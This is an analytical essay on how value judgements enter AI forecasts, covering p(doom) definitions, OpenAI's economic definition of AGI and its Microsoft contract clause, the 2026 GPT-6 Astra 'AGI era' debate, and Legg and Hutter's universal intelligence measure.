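# Value judgements inside AI forecasts: AGI, transformative AI, alignment and catastrophe

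## How a forecast can contain a value judgement

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually come as a date or a probability. One researcher gives a median year for the arrival of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that very roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Another gives the chance that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Readers compare these numbers, average them and base policy arguments on them. They tend to assume that people who give different numbers expect different things to happen.

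Two forecasters can assign the same probability to every possible future, however detailed its description, and still report different probabilities of catastrophe because they disagree about which of those futures would be catastrophes. More evidence about AI would not resolve this disagreement.

Something similar has already happened with AGI, though the dispute was about an existing model rather than a future one. In 2023 a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

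### What a forecast puts a number on

A forecasting quantity is whatever a forecast puts a number on, such as the date of an event, its probability, or the size of a change. To check a forecast later, people need resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a forecasting question is settled. Every question on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has them. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to leave little room for discretion and to apply a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event in the criteria happened.

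The questions "Will the US decline as a world power?" and "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" do not clearly pass this test. Metaculus recommends breaking such questions into narrower ones. For the first, it suggests asking whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its status as the top reserve currency, and whether publicly held debt will rise above 200% of GDP.

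A question can fail the clairvoyance test because its wording is vague or because its answer depends on a value judgement. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of the second problem. It rules out "Will Congress do a good job?" and suggests "Will Congress' approval rating be above 40% on December 1, 2026?" instead. A clairvoyant who foresaw every vote and every poll could answer the approval question at once, but to answer the other they would also need a view about what a good Congress does.

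### Thick concepts and mixed claims

The value judgement in a word like "good" is obvious, but it is harder to spot in words that look like descriptions. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel", "selfish" and "courageous" do, and thin if it does little except evaluate, as "good" and "wrong" do. The label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), whose examples, as quoted by Scanlon, include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Williams held that the use of such words is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether somebody lied depends on what they said and what they believed, but calling it a lie normally also gives a reason against doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same point about "selfish", which evaluates an act as bad in some way but applies only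 if the agent also put themselves ahead of others.

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Hilary Putnam (2004) argued that the evaluation in a word like "cruel" helps determine which cases the word applies to. A historian can use "cruel" to describe a monarch, and a parent can use it to condemn a teacher. If we try to keep only the descriptive part by replacing "cruel" with "causing deep suffering", we pick out the wrong cases. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally being cruel, while someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam thought that people can sort these cases only if they can take up the evaluative point of view, at least in imagination. Philosophers still dispute whether a thick concept can in principle be split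 into a description and an attitude, but the argument about forecasts depends only on the weaker claim that people with different values may sort the same cases differently.

Several terms in AI forecasting may be thick concepts. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes AGI as one, with both descriptive criteria (which tasks and abilities fall under it) and normative criteria (what counts as good behaviour in a machine). The philosopher Niklas Möller makes a similar argument about "risk" and "safety", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

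What happens when a thick concept turns up inside an empirical claim? The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova has the most useful account. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a hypothesis mixed if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. At least one of its variables has a definition that presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about the nature of that variable.

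"Prudential" here means concerned with what is good for a person. Scientists' preferences for simple or general theories don't make a claim mixed.

One example is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being in at least three ways, as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, as people's satisfaction with their own lives, or as flourishing, which covers things like competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Researchers who choose among these take a side, perhaps without noticing, on what it means for a life to go well. The choice also limits what a study can find. Alexandrova points out that life-satisfaction questionnaires can never identify a constant complainer who is doing well, and measures of emotion can never identify a tortured artist who is doing well. The measures also don't move together closely enough for the choice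 to be harmless. In a shorter essay, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton in which different aspects of subjective experience correlate differently with income, so how much money matters for well-being depends on the measure.

Unemployment is a more everyday case. The concept covers people who are involuntarily out of work, and "involuntarily" requires a judgement about which options a person could reasonably be expected to take. US government statisticians handle this largely by asking whether someone without a job is available for work and has looked for it in the past four weeks. The count therefore leaves out a worker who gave up after a year of rejections, and a parent who would take a job if childcare cost less but hasn't been searching. A statistician makes no moral judgement when applying the rule, but the people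 who wrote it had to decide whom it should cover, and everyone who quotes the rate adopts their decision. Alexandrova allows for such cases, in which a researcher who follows a set procedure implicitly takes on the judgement of whoever founded it.

"AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100" fits the definition as it stands, since it is a causal hypothesis whose effect is a loss of something valuable. "AGI will arrive before 2035" isn't obviously causal or statistical in the intended sense. But Alexandrova says that the causal wording is there for simplicity and that measures and theories can be mixed too, so the extension to forecasts is a small one. (Alexandrova also argues that science should keep its mixed claims rather than purge them.)

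### Four probabilities from one set of beliefs

The effect on a probability is easy to write down. Divide the future into outcomes that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and make the descriptions fine enough that no missing fact would change anyone's mind about how to classify them. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$. Let $T$ be the value-laden term, and let $c_v(i)$ equal 1 if a person with values $v$ places outcome $i$ under $T$, and 0 if they don't. Then

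$$P_v(T) = \sum_i p_i \, c_v(i).$$

The probability of a value-laden event is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes that count as that event under a given set of values. The $p_i$ reflect the forecaster's beliefs about the world, and the $c_v(i)$ reflect the values.

Here is an invented example. Four forecasters all believe the following about the long-run result of advanced AI:

- Humanity goes extinct: 2%.
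- People survive and live well, but AIs hold power: 10%.
- A permanent human dictatorship rules, served by obedient AI: 8%.
- Everything else: 80%.

None of them regards anything in the last group as a catastrophe. They differ about the other three.

| What the forecaster regards as catastrophic | Extinction (2%) | AIs hold power (10%) | Dictatorship (8%) | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
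| Only the end of humanity | yes | no | no | 2% |
| Extinction, or people living under permanent tyranny | yes | no | yes | 10% |
| Extinction, or humans losing power to machines | yes | yes | no | 12% |
| Any of the three | yes | yes | yes | 20% |

The highest answer is ten times the lowest, even though all four forecasters agree on the facts. When forecasters have the same beliefs, the gap between any two of them comes entirely from the outcomes they classify differently. All four count extinction, which they put at 2%, and the contested outcomes add up to 18%, so every answer must lie between 2% and 20%. If they all thought the contested outcomes had a combined probability of one in a thousand, their values would hardly affect their answers.

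Similar forecasts can also hide a large disagreement. The forecasters at 10% and 12% classify outcomes with a combined probability of 18% in opposite ways, but the two differences nearly cancel, so a survey would record a gap of only two points. The forecasters might well disagree about whether to keep powerful AI under the command of a single government.

A forecaster may also be unsure about the values themselves. Suppose a fifth person shares the same beliefs and is certain that extinction and dictatorship are catastrophes, but thinks there is a 50% chance that a good life under AI rule is one too. This person would naturally replace the 0 or 1 with 50%, which gives 2% + 5% + 8% = 15%. Someone who saw only the 15% couldn't tell how much of it came from prediction and how much from moral doubt.

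People do divide roughly along these lines, and in practice they disagree most about the second outcome. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) regard disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rises rapidly. In an exchange under *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, a commenter grants that many people would not call such a future "doom", but insists that permanent disempowerment meets the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. *Taboo P(doom)* criticises that definition for grouping extinction with the loss of most of humanity's future resources, and argues that the two outcomes deserve quite different starting probabilities.

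Some forecasters publish the components of their total, which lets readers recalculate it under different values. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the figures that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within that period at 46%. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Half of the takeover figure, 11 points, involves most people dying. A reader who accepted all of Christiano's estimates could report a "probability of doom" of 20%, 22% or 46%, depending mostly on whether doom means mass death, loss of control or an irreversibly messed-up future.

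There is less evidence on whether the choice of term changes how much real groups disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together AI-risk sceptics and more worried forecasters. The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. On a broader question, whether AI will cause extinction, major declines in population or very low self-reported well-being within a thousand years, their medians were 30% and 40%. The gap may be smaller partly because the broader question includes more bad outcomes, but it also covers a much longer period, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

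Value judgements can enter forecasts of dates and sizes in the same way. Suppose one forecaster will say that AGI has arrived once software can do most office work, and a second will wait until the software also deals honestly with the people it works for. The second condition can't be met before the first, so if the forecasters have identical beliefs, the second forecaster's median date can't be earlier than the first's. In a forecast of a size, such as a score that combines several abilities, the choice of how much weight to give each ability can be a value judgement.

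These value judgements differ from wishful thinking, in which hopes or fears distort the $p_i$ themselves. They also differ from the kind described in Rudner (1953), *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner argues that how sure we must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a claim that a drug is free of lethal poison needs stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Jeffrey (1956) disputed that scientists accept or reject hypotheses at all, and that reply seems to fit a forecaster who only reports a probability. The four forecasters above would still disagree whether or not Rudner is right.

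### Three ways values enter

How much trouble a value judgement causes depends on where it enters the forecast. The classification below is new, though it borrows from Alexandrova's distinctions.

Value judgements enter a forecast most mildly through the choice of topic. People forecast an outcome because it matters to them, but they define and settle the question on facts. People who dread the dollar losing its place as the top reserve currency and people who would welcome it can settle whether it has happened from the same table of central-bank holdings. Metaculus more or less builds this into its guidelines, which ask question writers to explain in the background section why a question is important and to write in a neutral tone. Values at this stage influence which questions people ask but don't change the answer to a given question. A site that asked only about deaths would produce no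 number for the dictatorship in the example.

A value judgement can also enter through the choice of measure, where it helps to fix the threshold, the weights or the exclusions. Facts then settle the question. The unemployment rate is one example, and "very low self-reported well-being" in the Forecasting Research Institute's question is another. Surveys could settle that part of the question, but anyone who thinks there is more to well-being than what people report would object that a population drugged into contentment could score well. Alexandrova offers a standard of impartiality that suits such cases. Once people have made all the value decisions about measures, methods and required levels of confirmation, non-cognitive values should play no further role in whether they accept the hypothesis. Forecasters who meet that standard and share the same beliefs will give the same answer to the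 question as written, even if they disagree about whether the measure is good.

They may still mislead others. Alexandrova describes two dangers in the science of well-being that also apply to AI forecasts. Imposition is building in a value judgement that the people concerned have good reason to reject, and inattention is failing to notice that one has built in a value judgement. A headline that turns "very low self-reported well-being" into "AI makes humanity worse off" is an example of inattention and probably also of imposition.

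A forecast contains a value judgement most strongly when someone must make one at resolution to say whether the event has happened. Examples are "Will Congress do a good job?" and the question of whether humanity has "messed up" its future. Two people can know the entire historical record and still disagree about the answer.

A platform can avoid this problem by appointing a judge. Metaculus, for example, allows only its own administrators to resolve questions. But forecasters are then predicting the judge's ruling. The forecaster who regards only extinction as a catastrophe, and would otherwise say 2%, should answer 20% if they expect the judge to count all three bad outcomes. All four forecasters would then agree, but an outsider would learn as much from their answer about the judge's values as about AI.

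### Vagueness and convention

Disputes over definitions are not always moral disputes. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product at a menu price below $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, as the date approached it was quite unclear how the bet should resolve, because the two had not specified what counted as "regularly" selling something or as a restaurant. An arbiter had to clarify the wording and settle the dispute. Cultured meat raises many ethical questions, which may be why they cared to bet on it, but what counts as a restaurant is not an ethical question.

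This is vagueness. It is related to ambiguity, where a phrase has several fairly clear meanings and nobody has said which one is meant. *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for a person's probability of an AI disaster, may refer to AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200 years, or to the chance of death given that somebody builds AGI, or given superintelligence. These could have very different probabilities. But a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, and people with opposed values could work from the same list of meanings without dispute.

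A convention draws a sharp line, but there is no special reason for the line to fall exactly where it does. The $100 in the bet and the 40% for Congress's approval rating are both conventions. A price limit of $110 would have worked just as well if the bettors had agreed on it beforehand.

Asking people why they would draw a line elsewhere is a better way to tell whether a problem is about wording or values than looking at the size of its effect on the forecast. An arbitrary cut-off or an unstated time frame can move a forecast further than a deep moral disagreement does. If people appeal to common usage, the available data or convenience, the problem is wording, and they can probably settle it by picking a definition. If they say that the proposed line leaves out people who have been wronged, or treats a real loss as nothing, they are making a value judgement, and a more precise definition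 will only make that judgement explicit.

A single definition often contains both conventions and value judgements. In defining unemployment, asking whether people looked for work in the past four weeks rather than five is a convention, but dropping the search requirement to include people who have despaired of finding work reflects a view about who is out of work against their will. Similarly, it matters little whether "major declines in population" start at 10% or 11%. But we have to judge what would be bad about a decline to decide whether it should count if it happens because people living comfortably alongside AI choose to have fewer children.

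## AGI as outperforming humans at economically valuable work: OpenAI's definition

One of the most widely quoted definitions of AGI comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't require consciousness or understanding. Applying it seems to take only labour statistics and a record of what machines can do.

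The Charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Somebody at OpenAI may therefore have to estimate that chance, and the estimate will depend on how they read "economically valuable", "most" and "outperform", which the Charter doesn't define.

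### Valued by whom, most of what, and better by what standard

"Economically valuable" work most naturally means work that people pay for. On that reading, looking after a toddler counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does, and cooking at home and nursing a sick relative don't count either. The definition could instead include any work that somebody would have to pay for if nobody did it for free, or any work that leaves people better off. Some people prefer to count only paid work for the practical reason that statisticians have good data on it. Others object that this treats raising children as worth nothing, which is a value judgement.

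Prices are also an odd guide to value within the paid economy. They depend on how much money the buyer has, so an hour spent on a rich person's tax return can count for more than an hour spent treating a poor person's wound. Wages reflect bargaining power, licensing rules and discrimination as well as the usefulness of the work. Someone who weights work by wages is therefore treating better-paid work as more important, even if they don't believe it is.

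"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be more than half of all tasks, jobs, hours or wages. A count of tasks is probably the least stable of these measures. If a list divides nursing into forty tasks and programming into ten, nursing gets four times the weight of programming, and whoever drew up the list may not have considered weights.

To say that a machine outperforms humans, we need to know which humans and at what. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI long before companies took up the term, finds that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone, but does it faster. Whether Astra performs better than Goertzel therefore depends on whether we count output per day or only the quality of the result. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia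 CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the economist Basil Halperin asked an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It managed this, but Halperin had to sit there "babysitting it for three hours", which raises the question of how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows.

In some jobs the standard of quality is partly moral. A debt collector who frightens more people into paying will bring in more money, and a care worker who hurries residents into bed will get through more of them in an evening. To say whether a machine that copies these methods outperforms a gentler human, we have to decide what doing the job well means, and even complete records of the machine's behaviour wouldn't settle that. So "economically valuable" and "most" bring in values through the choice of measure, while "outperform" can require a value judgement when the forecast is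 resolved. This should rarely happen in bookkeeping, but it could happen all the time in teaching or psychotherapy.

Other wordings are also in use. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning the economy. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the company's definition as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as or better than a human. This test is much easier to pass, because a system only has to match humans and because "cognitive" excludes a large part of the world's work. Anyone applying it also has to decide which tasks are cognitive, and whether they include work such as looking after a confused old man.

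### An invented economy

A small example shows how far the weights can move the answer. Suppose that an economy has only three kinds of paid work:

| Work | Share of paid hours | Share of wages | Hourly wage (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 25% | 2.50 |
| Office work | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Manual and care work | 60% | 35% | 0.58 |

An AI system outperforms people at software and office work but not at manual and care work. Let $b_j$ equal 1 if the system outperforms people at work of kind $j$, and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the weight we give to that kind of work. The system's share of economically valuable work is then

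$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j b_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The $b_j$ describe the machine, but we choose the weights $w_j$. If we weight by wages, the share is 25% + 40% = 65%, and the system is AGI. If we weight by hours, the share is 10% + 30% = 40%, and the system is not AGI.

Counting unpaid work equal to half of all paid hours would raise the total to 150 hours for every 100 paid hours. If the system is no better than people at any of the unpaid work, its 40 hours make up only 27% of that total.

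Someone who prefers to measure work by wages can also include unpaid work by assigning it the wage it would have earned, but the result depends on which wage they choose. If an hour at home is valued at what manual and care workers earn, unpaid work adds 50 × 0.58, or about 29 units, to a total wage bill of 100. The system's share is then 65/129, just over half. If an hour at home is valued at the average wage, unpaid work adds 50 units and the share drops to 43%.

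| Weights | System's share | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 65% | yes |
| Paid hours | 40% | no |
| Paid and unpaid hours | 27% | no |
| Wages, with unpaid work at the care worker's rate | 50.3% | barely |
| Wages, with unpaid work at the average rate | 43% | no |

Another problem with using wages is that AI can change them. Suppose that competition from AI halves the total wages of software and office workers and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Those two kinds of work now account for 32.5 units out of 67.5, or 48%, so the system no longer counts as AGI even though it is as capable as before. Fixing the weights at their level in some base year avoids this. The choice of year is mostly a convention, though people would need to agree on it in advance.

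Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on these choices. A forecaster might be sure that AI will outperform people at software in 2027, at office work in 2030, and at manual and care work in 2038. That forecaster should date AGI to 2030 if work is weighted by wages and to 2038 if it is weighted by hours. (Including unpaid hours lowers the system's share but leaves the date at 2038, since all paid work together makes up 67% of the larger total.) If OpenAI's board shared these expectations about a rival project in 2029, it would put the chance of AGI within two years at 100% using wages and at zero using hours. Whether the board had to help the rival would therefore depend on which weights were used, and the Charter doesn't specify them.

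### What can be said for the definition

OpenAI's definition still has merit, mainly because market value is measurable. Many governments already collect hours and wages by occupation, so people who disagree about the weights can calculate the answer that each other's weights would give. Once a question writer has fixed the weights and the standard of performance, people with opposed values should usually agree on the answer. We can't expect the same agreement under a definition that requires a machine to "really" think.

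The definition is also about something that matters to a great many people. Most households live on wages. Someone who thinks that the labour market rewards the wrong things still has reason to want to know when machines will be able to do the work that it rewards. Goertzel complains to Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and as a remark about intelligence that seems right. It is a less arbitrary point for an employer, who may start to prefer the machine there. (Whether they do will also depend on the price, which the Charter leaves out. A system that outperforms an accountant at ten times the cost won't replace many accountants.)

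But people care about the economy for different reasons, so they have reason to weight work differently. Someone worried about mass unemployment should probably weight it by hours or number of workers. Someone worried about income-tax revenue should weight it by wages, and someone asking who will look after the old should include unpaid care. Economists make a similar choice when they leave most unpaid household work out of GDP. The defence works well for a forecast that states its weights and the reason for them, but less well for the Charter's definition, which gives neither.

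### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and for several years it would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) reconstructs the companies' agreement on AGI in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

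Willison remarks that a contract like this needs something more concrete than the Charter's definition. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, which would free it from its obligations, and Microsoft from a late one, which would prolong its rights. Both figures in the invented economy above are correct, but OpenAI's lawyers would cite the 65% and Microsoft's the 40%.

OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have tried profit as a neutral test of AGI. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on an undisclosed agreement the companies made in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

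This makes sense as a commercial bargain, because Microsoft's rights would last until OpenAI could pay its early backers everything it owed them. But the test has little to do with intelligence, or even with economically valuable work, because profit depends on competition. Halperin suggests to Roytburg that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, could leave AI companies "kind of like Uber and Lyft", earning money but without the profits of a Google or an Apple. A system that did most of the world's paid work could easily pass the test if its owner had a monopoly, but could earn its owner very little if a competitor sold an equally good one at cost.

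The test also relied partly on judgement. An accountant can add up the profits a company has made, but someone has to judge how much its systems have the *ability* to generate. Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it would declare this too early.

In October 2025 the companies brought in an arbiter. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced. The panel's decision would have had large consequences:

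- OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service would also last until AGI.

Some of the new terms already made AGI matter less. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

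The announcement gave no criteria for the panel. Anyone forecasting "AGI under the contract" would have had to estimate both the chance that OpenAI would declare AGI and the chance that the panel would agree. The first depended partly on whether a declaration would benefit OpenAI, and the second on how the experts would interpret a disputed term. The panel would have protected Microsoft from a self-interested ruling by OpenAI, but its members would still have had to choose a meaning for AGI or apply one that the companies had chosen.

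Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the October terms still stood, but two months later they dropped the trigger. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. The companies said they wanted certainty and greater predictability.

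The companies needed to know how long the payments would last and how large they could get. A date and a cap settled both without anyone having to say what AGI is, which makes them a neutral restatement in the previous section's terms. But the new payment schedule, which ends in 2030, leaves out a value judgement. The original clause treated AGI as too important to license on ordinary commercial terms, which fits the Charter's commitment to use AGI for everyone's benefit.

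### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI could use the term AGI more freely once no contract depended on it. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

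OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that August he was calling the term not useful, according to Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025). The principles he published for OpenAI in 2026 also put less weight on AGI than its 2018 Charter did, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes.

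Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less hesitant, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts his post with a call the same day from OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test: whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang's September post didn't mention this test. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that in late August he had told investors that AGI made little sense as a milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks.

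The AGI Society, a research association, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold. The tests it surveys include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which assesses whether a machine can do people's jobs and so comes closest to the Charter's definition. They also include ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus and Brundage regard success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

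Astra's results were impressive but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the other proposed tests, and the comparison for the Imitation Game relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

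Even a single test could give very different scores. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the benchmark, warns that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

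It is also unclear what counts as one system in this comparison. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several AI systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. The Charter uses the plural "systems", so OpenAI could perhaps count them together. A clearer definition could solve this problem of wording.

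### What were they disagreeing about?

Very little of the September argument concerned what Astra could do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the language models of several years ago, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do from far less reading. Both could accept every score in the AGI Society's comparison and still disagree. Much of this is ordinary ambiguity, because Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth, Bach about efficient learning, and the Charter about economically valuable work.

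Halperin said that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". This used an ability-based definition, under which AGI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Brockman seems to have meant something looser. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads the phrase "AGI era" as a historical claim. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones, and people may one day see Astra the same way. If that is what Brockman meant, no test result from September 2026 could refute the claim.

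Values probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. People who call a machine a general intelligence are often also saying that others should celebrate, worry or invest, and people can disagree about that while agreeing on the machine's scores. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Nvidia does sell the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, but an incentive to make a claim isn't part of what the claim means. Share prices didn't settle the disagreement either. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2% while CoreWeave, a company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the companies most exposed to OpenAI were rising because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead.

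Whether Astra outperformed people at most paid work was a factual question that could be investigated. Bauschard applied the Charter's definition and concluded that the public evidence didn't show that it did. OpenAI has its own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the launch materials left it out. A GDPval score would have given Brockman and the doubters a result to debate, though it wouldn't have settled how to count a parent's day with a toddler.

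## AGI as a score on tests of mental abilities

If AGI is defined by mental ability rather than work, nobody has to decide what a parent's day with a toddler is worth. Several researchers have defined general intelligence without mentioning markets or wages, but they still had to choose which problems or abilities to include and how to combine the results.

### Universal intelligence

The most general of these definitions is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is any game or problem that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each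 correct guess. An agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
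- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.

An agent therefore scores well by collecting a lot of reward in many environments, especially simple ones. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess.

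Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid value judgements. They point out that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on which problems it contains and how much each one counts, and that culture and values influence both. They write that their own measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

The formula still depends on some choices. Each environment has its own goal, and the formula has no term for whether that goal is worth achieving. If an environment that rewards poisoning a village well takes as many bits to describe as one that rewards cleaning it, skill at either counts equally. That seems right if intelligence is only about finding means to ends, but people who think an intelligent being would also see which ends are worth pursuing won't accept it.

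Another choice is how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, and another that earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds while it explores and 1.0 per round after that. The quick learner leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter say that which agent is better depends on how much we value reward now against reward later. They avoid setting one discount rate for all environments by capping the total reward in each at 1, so the relative weight of early and late rewards is built into each environment.

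The weighting by simplicity is more controversial. Legg and Hutter defend it with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link they draw between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

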